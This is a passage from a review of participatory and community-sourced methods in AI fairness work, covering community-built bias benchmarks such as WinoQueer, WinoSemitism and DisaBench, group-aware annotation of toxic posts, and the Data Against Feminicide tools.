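| A standard measure as it stands | 15 | Among people with good credit, unskilled workers are as likely as others to get a good rating. |
| Standard measures combined | 8 | Changing someone's gender never changes their rating, and men and women get good ratings at the same rate. |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | Few people with good credit get a bad rating, whatever their group. |
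| A rule about how the model decides | 18 | The model must not use gender, foreign-worker status or whether someone has a telephone. |

Experts usually pick one measure of fairness and apply it to legally protected characteristics such as sex and race. In this study, only two of the 15 criteria that used a standard measure concerned age or gender. One participant wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, although tests on credit data usually treat only the young as a protected group. Participants also set their own limits on how much unfairness to accept, mostly between 0% and 20%, and two rejected a single cut-off.

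The rules about how the model decides differ most from standard practice, which mostly measures outcomes. Ten of these 18 rules only withheld certain facts from the model. Experts might fairly criticise this as a way to make outcomes equal, since a model can often infer gender from other facts. But one participant said that a lender should look at savings and salary, and that gender was irrelevant. Leaving gender out partly addresses that objection, even if approval rates stay unequal.

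Participants scored an average of 88.9 out of 100 on a test of fairness concepts afterwards, so the task was not too hard for them. It is much less certain how well their choices represent those of borrowers in general, because Luo and colleagues recruited through a university and nobody's loan was at stake. The eight examples may also have influenced what people wrote, although a pilot suggested otherwise.

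### Categories that do not travel

Someone has to decide which groups the group measures compare. Most fairness research has compared races and genders, the categories that dominate American debate. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts who had long worked with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. They concluded that a fairness test for India also has to consider caste (a ranked social identity people are born into), religion, class and several other divisions.

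Datasets often leave caste out, and the usual clues to group membership work differently in India. A surname can reveal caste or religion. A postcode is a strong clue to race in American cities with a history of segregation, but many Indian postcodes have slums next to expensive houses. Clues also vary within India. One interviewee explained that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, while in a village its owner is "the richest in town".

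Fairness statistics also assume that each record belongs to one person. In India women often borrow phones, and male heads of household answer surveys on their behalf. One interviewee had studied women who expected credit scores to be biased against women, so they took out loans in the names of male relatives and repaid them. An analyst who calculated repayment rates from those records would attribute the women's reliability to men.

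Ideas of fairness differ too. The equal opportunity measure has its roots in American law. Nearly all the interviewees brought up reservations, India's constitutional quotas for disadvantaged groups. A quota sets a group's share in advance, so it is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity. Someone who thinks of fairness in terms of reservations may find approval rates of 50% and 20% hard to defend, however accurate the lender is.

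Most of the interviewees were experts describing other people's situations. Their accounts give strong reasons to doubt the imported assumptions, but weaker evidence of what people from oppressed castes would choose instead. Sambasivan and colleagues say that adapting a measure to India could be window dressing if engineers stay as distant from these communities as they are now.

### Choosing from someone else's list

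From 2011, parents in San Francisco could rank any of the city's 72 public elementary schools, and an algorithm satisfied their rankings as efficiently as it could. The algorithm made segregation worse, and the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. In 2018 the school district voted to redesign the system. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents and concluded that a ranking leaves out much of what people need. Researching schools took time that some families lacked, and a distant school was little use to a parent without a car. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, but parents could rank only existing schools.

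The same objection applies to WeBuildAI. Its participants could say which pantry should get the bread, but not that the charity should hire drivers so that distance mattered less. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust when people have fairly equal power and resources, and they cite WeBuildAI on this point. Where power is unequal, they want people to discuss a system's goals and rules as well as rank its outputs.

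Lee and colleagues had already answered part of the objection that experts made up the options in WeBuildAI. They took the eight factors from earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders, keeping those that came up most often and had reliable data. The dispatcher can also act on things that no factor covers, such as a pantry where peaches are popular because it makes pies. Lee and colleagues admit that their own views may have influenced the list, and they planned to let participants comment online on the factors, the choice of stakeholders and the measures of success. This is a reasonable reply, but it does not help someone who wants a different remedy altogether.

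Pairwise questions can also miss priorities that concern the decisions as a whole, and a better list would not solve this. For example, someone who wants equal approval rates for two groups cannot apply that priority to a choice between two loan applicants, one from each group, without knowing who else is getting a loan. If they have to choose, they will do so for some other reason, and the model will learn that reason instead. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows mathematically that pairwise answers can erase such priorities completely, even when the researcher knows that they might exist. WeBuildAI partly avoided this because two of its factors recorded how recently and how often an organisation had received food, so a participant could favour one that had gone without.

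Forced choices also hide doubt, because someone torn between need and distance has to answer as firmly as someone who is sure. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Flanigan and Si also suggest asking people to state their priorities directly.

One WeBuildAI participant had already come to a similar view. The trained model predicted 90% of his answers and his own scoring rule only 76%, but he chose the rule because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than individual cases. Lee and colleagues report that a staff member made the opposite choice. The rule she wrote favoured poorer areas, while her pairwise answers favoured short trips. She chose the model trained on her answers because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

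## What changes when the affected community supplies the data?

The staff and volunteers of 412 Food Rescue chose between organisations that researchers had invented, but researchers can also ask an affected community an open question and build a dataset from the answers. In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into a bias benchmark, a fixed set of test items that measures whether a language model treats groups differently. Researchers have since adapted the method for Jewish people and for the Norwegian, German and Dutch languages.

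A year earlier, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards WinoQueer*, had written all the test sentences themselves. They checked whether a model rated the sentence about a straight couple as more likely in pairs such as "John held hands with Mary" and "Jennifer held hands with Mary". Two versions of BERT, an early language model, did so in 74% and 76% of pairs. But sentences about couples cannot test whether a model associates gay people with being confused or asexual people with being unhappy, which are the kinds of stereotypes the survey supplied.

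### From survey answers to sentence pairs

Felkner and colleagues recruited English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults through university mailing lists, online community groups and social media. They asked which stereotypes had harmed each person, whether about LGBTQ+ people in general, the person's gender identity, their orientation, or the two combined. They counted anything from emotional discomfort to violence or a lost job as harm. People could skip questions or stop at any time.

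The researchers read every answer, sorted them by identity and picked out the most common complaints. They wrote these as 182 short phrases, called predicates, and used a program to insert them into sentences.

| Ingredient | Number | Example | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 182 | "have family issues" | Respondents' answers, which the researchers condensed |
| Template | 11 | "All ___ people ___." | The researchers, drawing on earlier work |
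| Name | 60, plus "he", "she" and "they" | James, Mary, Ashe | US census data and lists of unisex names |
| Identity group | 9 | bisexual | The researchers, starting from an existing list |

The resulting dataset has 45,540 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ group, and the other is identical except that it names straight, heterosexual, cis or cisgender people. The dataset's size is a little misleading, because the community supplied 182 predicates and each appears in about 250 pairs on average.

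### Scoring one pair

A language model assigns probabilities to words, and the benchmark compares the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. A mild pair from the German adaptation is "Masculine women drink beer" and "Feminine women drink beer", which differ only in their first word.

Some models, called masked models, learn by filling in gaps. To score a sentence, the tester hides each shared word in turn, notes the probability that the model gives to the correct word, and adds up the logarithms:

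score = log P(women) + log P(drink) + log P(beer)

Each probability depends on all the other words in the sentence. Suppose a model gave these (invented) figures:

| Hidden word | In the "Masculine" sentence | In the "Feminine" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| women | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| drink | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| beer | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Score | −5.12 | −5.52 |

The "Masculine" sentence has the higher score, so the pair counts as stereotyped. A model's bias score is the percentage of all pairs that count as stereotyped, and 50 is neutral. Autoregressive models, which include the models behind chatbots, write from left to right, so for them the tester uses the probability of each shared word given only the words before it.

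The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. If the probability of "beer" in the "Masculine" sentence were 0.15 instead of 0.30, that sentence would score −5.81, lower than the other one. The model would still link beer more strongly with masculine women, but the lower probability of "women" after "masculine" would outweigh that link. Beuk and Spanakis (2026) warn in *WinoQueer-NL*, a Dutch adaptation, that differences in how common the identity terms are can distort scores in this way, so a low bias score may not mean that a model is fair.

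The score also counts a small difference between the two sums as much as a large one. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) therefore added a "soft score" that compares the sizes of the sums. For the beer example, it is 100 × 5.52 / (5.12 + 5.52), or 51.9, barely above the neutral value of 50.

### What the corrected results show

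Felkner and colleagues found a bug in their evaluation code after publication and issued corrected figures. In these, the 20 models tested averaged 66.50, meaning that the stereotyped sentence was more likely in about two out of three pairs. Every model scored above 50, with scores ranging from 55.83 to 79.83. The average was highest for stereotypes about asexual people (75.85) and lowest for those about "queer" people (60.03).

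Individual models' scores varied much more. One version of BERT scored 92 on stereotypes about transgender people and 27 on those about pansexual people. An overall score hides this difference, as would a test that treated LGBTQ+ people as a single group.

The four versions of BERT scored between 64 and 74 overall. BERT had also done badly on the sentences that the researchers wrote themselves, and those were enough to show that it was biased. The survey let the researchers identify which stereotypes were involved and whom they concerned.

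The score concerns sentences that the tester wrote, so it does not show that these models insult gay people twice as often as straight people. Beuk and Spanakis caution that such measures do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. The models are also old and small. The largest had 7.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while many models already in use had hundreds of billions.

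The 295 respondents were volunteers who happened to see the call. Of those who gave their age, 79% were under 30, and 76% of those who named a country lived in the United States. Only about five of the 228 people who answered the question on race were Black. This skew matters less for a benchmark than for an opinion poll, since a stereotype can be worth testing for even if only one person reports it. But a stereotype that mainly harms older Black lesbians could easily be missing, and adding more sentence pairs would not make up for stereotypes that nobody reported.

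### Text by the community and text about it

Felkner and colleagues also used community material to try to reduce the bias. They fine-tuned two copies of 16 of the models, which means they trained the finished models a little further on chosen text. They trained one copy of each on 4.3 million tweets about LGBTQ+ topics and the other on about 119,000 US news articles. The idea was that people write about themselves with more understanding than journalists do.

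The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news articles and to 49.5 with the tweets. (The paper gives the average falls as 10.28 and 17.98 points. Both are about a point too large, because they include out-of-date figures for one model.)

The models trained on tweets averaged 49.5, but half of them scored below 50, one at 36.7. Those models now gave the stereotypes a higher probability when applied to straight or cisgender people. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out what a score below 50 means. If the goal is to be close to 50, the fairer comparison is the average distance from it, which was 7.5 points with the tweets and 9.2 with the news. The tweets still did better, but by much less than the average scores suggest. Fine-tuning worked best on stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in general and much less well on those about smaller groups, such as asexual and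 non-binary people. Training on the news articles even raised the average score for stereotypes about asexual people.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the community. The researchers found the tweets by searching for hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights and the numbers of anti-trans bills, without checking who had written them. Some authors were presumably straight allies, and the researchers expected some spam. Tweets also differ from news in style, and searching by campaign hashtag favors supportive tweets. The experiment is decent evidence that supportive tweets reduced these scores more than news did. Showing that the authors' identity made the difference would require comparing similar texts by community members and non-members.

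Morch and Braun's later experiment does not settle this, because they trained each German model on a mixture of posts from Mastodon, a social network, and articles from *taz*, a left-wing newspaper. The average score on their community dataset fell from 56 to 47. The average on a German translation of WinoQueer was already about 49 and hardly changed.

### Antisemitism

The method transferred well to another community. In *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) surveyed 203 Jewish people recruited through synagogues, student organisations, social media and personal contacts. Respondents marked whether each stereotype in a list of common ones was positive, neutral or negative and whether they had experienced it. They could then add others. An expert in Jewish studies helped write the background questions and chose the names for the test sentences.

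The resulting benchmark, WinoSemitism, has 58,816 pairs, which contrast Jews with Christians or with secular, atheist or nonreligious people. The same 20 models averaged 69.03 on it, and all scored above 50.

The survey was less successful at covering subgroups of the community. Most respondents were white, American and Ashkenazi (of Central or Eastern European descent), and very few were Sephardi, Mizrahi or Persian Jews. Nearly all the answers concerned Jews in general. Models averaged 84 on stereotypes about Jewish women, but Felkner, Thompson and May treat this as anecdotal because the set was so small. Researchers who survey a whole community will usually learn most about its largest groups unless they make a special effort to reach the others.

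### German and Dutch

A translated benchmark keeps stereotypes from the country where it was written. Morch and Braun translated WinoQueer into German and also ran a new survey, so they could compare the translated data with the survey data on the same eight models.

In thousands of sentences, Google's software translated "queer" into German as *seltsam* (strange) and "straight" as *gerade* (as in a straight line). Morch and Braun had to change 64% of the translations, including the names.

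For the new dataset, 103 queer people reported 430 experiences of stereotyping, and the researchers removed duplicates to leave 387 pairs. The most common stereotype, with 27 mentions, was that being queer is a phase or a sign of confusion. Another, with 20 mentions, was that people are only queer because of the media, trends or a wish for attention.

Morch and Braun report that non-binary identities make up 26.4% of the new dataset and 3.8% of the translated one, but the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing. In the new dataset's table of identities, non-binary identities account for 238 of 902 labels, so 26.4% is a share of labels, not of pairs or respondents. The dataset has more labels than its 387 pairs because one statement can target several groups. The 238 labels may also cover fewer than 238 pairs, since the non-binary category combines several identities, such as agender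 and genderfluid, and one pair might count under more than one.

The 3.8% is a share of pairs, and it partly reflects how the program built WinoQueer. The program combined "non-binary" with only the 20 non-binary names, but "bisexual" and "transgender" with all 60, so the researchers' choice of names affected how much weight each group's answers got. It also gave "LGBTQ" and "queer" four contrasting terms each, while other identities got two. Those two umbrella labels make up 44% of the benchmark. About a quarter of the original respondents were non-binary, so the small share does not show that non-binary people had little to report.

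The average score was 49.3 on the translated pairs and 56.3 on the community's pairs. Morch and Braun suggest that translated stereotypes may not match the way Germans express them. This is plausible, especially because a model trained only on German text scored 83 on the community's pairs and 56 on the translated ones. But the new dataset is small, and its mix of identities differs from that of the translated set.

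The two datasets differ most on stereotypes about non-binary people, which scored 68.7 in the translation and 35.7 in the community data. Someone using only the translation would conclude that the models were strongly biased against non-binary people, but the community data suggests the opposite. Morch and Braun write that bias against transgender and non-binary people is consistently the strongest, but for non-binary people this holds only in the translation. The reversal could come from the stereotypes, their wording or the contrasting terms, and the scores alone don't show which.

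Beuk and Spanakis surveyed 43 Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people to correct a translated set of 171 stereotypes. Six to nine people judged whether each stereotype was recognisable in the Netherlands. The researchers dropped 26 that too few people recognised and added 22 from respondents' own experiences, including that queer people have blue hair or do not want children.

The bias score averaged a near-neutral 50.53 across 13 models, but Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, scored 96 on stereotypes about non-binary people and 6 on those about gay men. The Dutch respondents also rated how offensive each stereotype was, and these ratings were almost unrelated to how strongly models preferred it. The bias score doesn't include these ratings, so a model gets the same score for associating queer people with creativity as for calling them a danger to children.

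### Does the type of model matter?

Felkner and colleagues reported that masked models seemed less biased than autoregressive ones. Morch and Braun reported the opposite for German and presented this as a contrast. The published scores support neither as a general rule. These are the averages by type, leaving out BART, a hybrid model:

| Test | Masked models | Autoregressive models |
|---|---|---|
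| WinoQueer, corrected | 67 | 64 |
| WinoSemitism | 67 | 72 |
| WinoQueer in German translation | 54 | 44 |
| German community dataset | 54 | 59 |

On the corrected WinoQueer scores, masked models are slightly more biased than autoregressive ones. The German translation gives the same order, but the German community dataset reverses it. The two types of model also need different scoring procedures, which may not be equally strict. A developer choosing between models would learn more by testing each one than by relying on its type.

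### What crowdworkers get wrong

Before WinoQueer, the standard tests of this kind were StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both are crowd-sourced. Their creators paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write stereotypes about many groups, and the workers did not have to belong to those groups or know much about them. WinoQueer and WinoSemitism are community-sourced, using stereotypes that members of the affected group reported.

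Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and found that it was often unclear what they measured. Felkner, Thompson and May list more faults in existing benchmarks, such as nonsensical sentences, vague stereotypes and stereotypes attached to the wrong group. CrowS-Pairs also treats being LGBTQ+ as a single yes-or-no attribute, and StereoSet's religion category covers Christianity, Islam and Hinduism, which leaves out antisemitism.

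People who have lived with a stereotype are unlikely to attach it to the wrong group when they describe it in a survey, and a large enough survey can separate what bisexual people face from what lesbians face. But WinoQueer, which is built from such a survey, uses the same paired sentences and the same score as CrowS-Pairs, so any fault in the format carries over.

Community-sourcing is also harder on researchers. Somebody has to read the answers, ideally a researcher from the same community, and that can mean spending hours reading detailed accounts of violence against people like themselves. Felkner, Thompson and May compare this to content moderation, which can traumatise the people who do it. They tried using GPT-3.5 to code the answers instead, but it did this badly.

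The term "community-sourced" can also be used loosely. For *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025), Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues collected 4,789 associations between nationalities and attributes from 83 people in 15 countries. Each participant used a program that showed them an association and let them add others, which later participants then rated. This helped avoid collecting the same well-known stereotypes repeatedly.

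In ten of the dataset's twelve topics, however, most entries described a nationality other than the participant's own, for example that the Japanese are problem solvers. Participants also reported positive and neutral stereotypes more readily about their own group than about others. The dataset is a good record of what Latin Americans have heard about various nationalities, but a weaker guide to what those nationalities find harmful.

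### Testing chatbots

Calculating a WinoQueer score requires the probability of each word, which companies that offer a model only through a chat window do not usually provide. People also use chatbots to get answers, so a test of a chatbot should evaluate the answers it writes.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested chat models in this way for harm to disabled people. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, held five online workshops where more than 100 disabled people described problems they had met when using AI and ways to trigger them, such as asking a question from an employer's point of view. The team worked with disabled contributors to sort the problems into twelve categories of harm, including pity, stereotyping and dangerous advice. The team then wrote 175 prompts, just under half of them ordinary questions not designed to provoke a bad answer.

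Three models released by 2025 (Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4) answered every prompt. Human raters, most of them with experience of disability, judged 23.6% of the 525 answers harmful. One answer instructed a blind person to check whether an egg was cooked by touching the hot pan. Another gave someone who was afraid to leave the house a full list of what could go wrong outside. Two automated filters, built to catch abuse and hate speech, flagged only 1% and 2% of the harmful answers. Such filters can be expected to miss answers like these two, which contain no slurs or insults.

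The workshops' contribution is harder to judge. Microsoft's own testers had already noticed several of the problems. Workshop participants recognised these and added others, but Kim and colleagues do not say which categories would have been missing without the workshops.

In *HESEIA*, Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues (2025) built a much larger dataset through a course for 370 Latin American secondary school teachers. The teachers and 5,370 of their students wrote 45,416 sentences about stereotypes connected with school subjects, such as "Poor people pollute more" for biology. In an early exercise, the teachers wrote contrasting sentences without seeing each other's answers, and found that even colleagues from the same region disagreed about which stereotypes were current. Four language models missed more of the stereotypes in this dataset than in earlier ones, which suggests that the teachers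 and students had found stereotypes that existing tests did not cover.

### How much the respondents decided

By the test for participation, WinoQueer's respondents were research subjects whom the researchers consulted. They supplied the stereotypes, but the researchers set the question, condensed the answers and chose the templates, identity groups and score. Respondents could leave the survey but could not change or stop the project. Some of the researchers belonged to the community; they describe the team as "queer people and allies". This probably helped them interpret the answers, but it did not give the respondents a say in the project.

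An anonymous survey may still have been the right choice. The subject is painful, and some people who would spend fifteen minutes describing a stereotype would not want to attend meetings about it or give their names. But the researchers could have asked respondents whether the 182 predicates captured what they meant, or which groups should count most in the overall score.

The Dutch respondents had somewhat more influence, because their ratings removed 26 stereotypes from the test. But some of the new stereotypes that people reported did not fit the templates, so Beuk and Spanakis left them out. The format was not open to discussion, which limited what the community could contribute.

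The HESEIA teachers helped write the consent form for their schools, planned the lessons with the university team and could replace the team's exercises with their own. In DisaBench, disabled contributors could veto a category of harm if the people it concerned did not find it meaningful. The veto gave real control over what the test measures, but only to the contributors who worked with the research team. The workshop participants came from a network of disabled employees, and disabled people who are out of work might have listed other harms.

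## What changes when community members label the data?

In ordinary annotation, researchers write a list of categories, and paid workers apply it to posts or pictures, usually alone and through an online platform. Several workers label each item, and the researchers keep the label most of them chose. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Data Work* that people tend to accept the researchers' instructions as correct. This system works well enough for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but less well for deciding whether a post demeans someone.

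### Outvoting two people in ten

Suppose ten annotators judge a post about a minority group. The two who belong to that group call it demeaning, and the other eight do not. The majority label is "not demeaning", and a dataset that stores only this label omits the two objections. A model trained on many such posts learns to leave them up. Testing the model will not expose the problem if the test posts have majority labels too, because a model that always agreed with the eight would score 100%.

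Researchers could record the same ten answers in other ways:

| Method | Result for this post |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not demeaning |
| Share of all annotators | 20% say demeaning |
| Separate share for each group | 100% of members and 0% of others say demeaning |
| Average of the two groups, weighted equally | 50% |

Recording that 20% of annotators objected is better than discarding their labels, but the figure would be the same if two careless outsiders had objected. Only a separate share for each group shows that both members of the targeted group did. Someone still has to decide what happens to the post. A platform might remove whatever most of the targeted group finds demeaning, or send any post that scores 50% when the groups are weighted equally to a human moderator.

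Two people are also a tiny sample. If one had ticked the wrong box, the group's share would have dropped from 100% to 50%. Researchers who want to report a small group's view have to recruit more of its members than an open call would bring in.

### How much identity matters

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) recruited 828 US residents through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Participants rated how toxic posts would be to the group each post mentioned, such as Muslims, women or Black people. Each of the 6,822 posts got three ratings from members of that group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

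In most of these disagreements, unlike the example above, outsiders saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. So a majority vote can fail a community both by leaving up abuse and by taking down posts that its members consider harmless.

Some of the 27.5% is noise. The annotators agreed only moderately (0.30 to 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so any two sets of three people would have differed on some posts. Members' and outsiders' ratings still differed significantly overall, but only weakly for posts about Latino and Mexican people.

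Existing moderation systems matched the members' labels on an average of 63.6% of posts. About 40% of the posts counted as toxic, so a system that labelled every post harmless would have scored about 60%. Suvarna and colleagues trained their own models on members' labels and beat the best existing system by 5.5%. Those models were also trained on posts from the same collection, which would have improved their results regardless of who labelled the posts. The posts came from a dataset of machine-written text, so people may disagree in different ways about real arguments online.

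Identity mattered less in an experiment by Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?* They showed 1,000 online workers pairs of near-identical comments, often toxic, that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. The workers said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. Age, politics and education significantly affected their own answers, but gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity did not. (Race and LGBTQ+ identity did affect what people thought the average American would say.)

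A model trained on one group's answers was not usually the best predictor of that group's answers. Training a separate model for each group and giving the models equal weight worked better. The combined models predicted the answers of people in overlapping groups, such as older women, better than a single model that counted every answer equally.

The two studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Suvarna and colleagues compared people a post was about with people it was not about, while Lerner and colleagues asked everyone about fairness between groups. Belonging to a group plausibly matters most when that group is the target.

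Annotators' beliefs, as well as their identity, affect how they label data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation research, cites a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who held more racist views tended to see less toxicity than other annotators did in anti-Black posts, and more in posts written in African-American English. Models learn such patterns. A 2019 study by Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive.

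Members of a group also disagree with each other, for instance about slurs that some of them have reclaimed. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) therefore warns against replacing one majority vote with another taken within the group. Newer models are designed to predict several groups' reactions instead of one average. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes one that accounts for both the annotator's group and the group a post targets, and reports that this reduces fairness gaps between groups.

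All these annotators still applied categories that researchers had written. Recruiting members of a group through a platform changes whose judgments are used as labels, but it doesn't let those members help decide what annotators are asked.

### Reading tweets from Chicago

Understanding some posts takes local knowledge that annotators may lack even if they share the poster's race or religion. The social work researcher Desmond Patton and colleagues developed a method called Contextual Analysis of Social Media, in which academics and people with relevant experience interpret posts together. They used it on tweets linked to Chicago gangs, where an outsider might easily mistake a quoted song lyric for a threat.

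*Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016) describes early work in which researchers hired two young men of colour from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence to explain what tweets meant. These "translations" became the first training data for a program meant to detect aggression and loss. The social work team also used them as a guide when they went back over tweets that looked like aggression or threats and asked why the person had written them. They looked at the person's wider profile and searched for events that might have triggered the tweet.

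*Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) describes a later dataset of 4,936 tweets from Gakirah Barnes (a powerful gang member who had died), her main contacts and similar users. Social work researchers labelled the tweets, and a group that included young people living in or next to Barnes's old neighbourhood settled their disagreements.

*Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) describes crowd work as unsuitable because crowdworkers would lack the context and showing them the tweets could seriously endanger the users' privacy. Social work students did much of the labelling instead, after five stages of training. Black and Latino residents involved in violence prevention programmes then checked the final labels, and their insights helped correct recurring mistakes. According to Gao and colleagues, the method picked up subtle meanings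 in text, images and emojis that the research team might otherwise have overlooked.

Asking residents only about disputed tweets saves them time, but it misses any mistake that all the outsiders share. If ten students all mistake the same lyric for a threat, residents never see the tweet. Having residents also check the labels that outsiders agree on, as the second 2018 project did, gives them a chance to catch these mistakes.

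### Recording the killings of women

Data Against Feminicide, which began in 2019–2020, started from work that activists were already doing, whereas the Chicago residents helped with a tool that researchers had planned. Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women, and activists often use the term to draw attention to the state's failure to prevent it. Official figures are often scant or disputed, so groups across the Americas find cases in the news and enter them one by one in their own databases. Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide* (2023) describes this work as research, careful record-keeping and remembering the people behind the records.

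The academics interviewed ten such groups and worked most closely with two of them on the design. The academics had imagined a system that would find cases, verify them and put them straight into a database, but the activists rejected this. Catherine D'Ignazio, one of the project's founders, recalls in MIT DUSP's *On Data Science and a Quest for Justice* that the activists considered witnessing the deaths, including the emotional burden, an important part of the work.

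The team built two modest tools. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places and ages in an article. The other searches the news every day, scores each article for how likely it is to report a feminicide, groups articles about the same death and emails the results to activists. A person still decides whether each case belongs in the database.

*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) presents the classifiers as an attempt to use feminist and participatory methods from the start, instead of correcting a finished system. Activists supplied examples of relevant and irrelevant articles and helped to label them. The default English and Spanish models were each trained on only about 400 articles. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports that the pilot model classified 81% of 74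 test articles correctly and found 93% of the relevant ones. That balance is sensible for activists because they can delete an irrelevant article, but may never hear of a death if the model misses the article about it.

Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Those recording all feminicides in a region found cases they would otherwise have missed. The three groups recording the deaths of Black or Indigenous women in the United States sometimes got no useful articles, or so many irrelevant ones that the alerts wasted their time. Each week, the groups rated whether the tools had made the work easier or less taxing. Those three groups averaged 2.55, 2.75 and 2.83 out of 5, while the other groups averaged 3.86.

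A classifier built with an affected community still failed part of that community. Dogan suggests that the examples included too few articles about Black and Indigenous women, and that journalists write about their deaths differently or not at all. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, add that reports often omit a victim's race and misgender trans victims, so the words a classifier would need are missing or wrong.

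The team built new datasets and models with these groups. For example, two models work together to find women killed by police. The first identifies articles about police violence in general, and the second, trained only on such articles, picks out the feminicides. In early tests, the specialised models returned a much higher proportion of relevant articles, but they could not find deaths that no newspaper had reported. The system also could not read some Black and Indigenous outlets, which publish only on Facebook, by text message or as PDFs.

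The system grew to serve 26 groups. For one American project, it searched about 15,000 articles a day and forwarded 0.94% of them, or roughly 140. An Argentine group told Bhargava and colleagues that the system "saves a lot of time, saves the emotional burden". Activists who wanted to remain witnesses can still read about each death without reading twenty versions of it. But the tool depended on a news archive that had problems in late 2021 and early 2022, and for more than three months the alerts delivered no articles from that archive.

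The project later held annotation workshops with five Brazilian organisations and started work on a Swahili model with a Kenyan group, according to Ars Electronica, an arts organisation that gave the project an honorary mention.

### Agreeing on categories in several languages

News reports can also do harm by blaming a victim or excusing her killer. Several members of the same team wondered whether a tool could help journalists and activists spot such reporting, and whether AI should be involved at all. Between December 2024 and October 2025, Gao and colleagues worked with 79 activists, journalists and others from 35 countries to label news stories for good and bad reporting.

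The first workshop had 50 participants and was held in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The researchers brought a draft list of categories based on existing reporting guidelines. In small groups, participants labelled one to three articles each and then discussed them. They wanted to label pictures as well as text. They also wanted to add a category for using the passive voice to excuse a killer, which is common in Spanish-language reports.

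The group could not agree on a single list for everyone. Participants disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a killing. Translation also caused problems. The draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but Spanish speakers understood it as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse such killings.

The researchers held separate workshops, one in Spanish with 31 people in May 2025 and one in English with 14 in July, rather than taking a vote or deciding for themselves. They sought what they call "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that participants negotiate for a particular purpose and setting. It lets people settle on categories that are consistent enough for building a tool, without claiming that the categories are right everywhere.

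This worked best in the Spanish workshop, where most participants came from Latin America and the researchers grouped them by country or region. The Mexican group discussed a story that repeatedly mentioned the victim's work as an escort, but first called the suspect a "client" and later a "banker". They wanted to label what a report tells readers about the killer too. In the Caribbean group, one participant had labelled "several machete blows" as sensationalism. Another pointed out that naming the weapon also portrays a poor neighbourhood as violent. The first participant agreed, recalling that reports of killings among the rich in Chile had a much more dignified tone. She or he decided that the detail was also "othering" and that the definition of that category should change.

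The discussion changed what the label meant, while a majority vote would have recorded only which label won. Reaching agreement was much harder in the English workshop, whose participants lived as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and had less shared context. Across the project, participants' shared commitment to feminism reduced friction. People who disagreed about whether these killings were a political problem might never have reached a consensus. Negotiation, like voting, can also silence a minority if its members get tired of arguing.

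After the workshops, 28 people labelled articles on their own, with a group chat and a weekly video call for questions. They labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 in total. Two of them later proposed a study of the disagreements in the dataset.

Pay was awkward throughout. The first workshop was unpaid, partly because 113 people had registered. At the later ones, participants received $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, and those who led a group received $100. For the individual labelling, the researchers wanted to recognise people who did more without rewarding only speed and volume, as piecework does. They paid everyone $40, plus $50 to $150 for larger contributions. The most anyone could earn was $190, or about $3 per article for the person who labelled 60.

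The researchers considered asking participants how to divide the money, but decided not to burden them with a consultation when budgets and university rules left little to decide. That was honest, but it gave participants less say over their own pay than over the meaning of "othering".

### Slurs and safety tests in Indian languages

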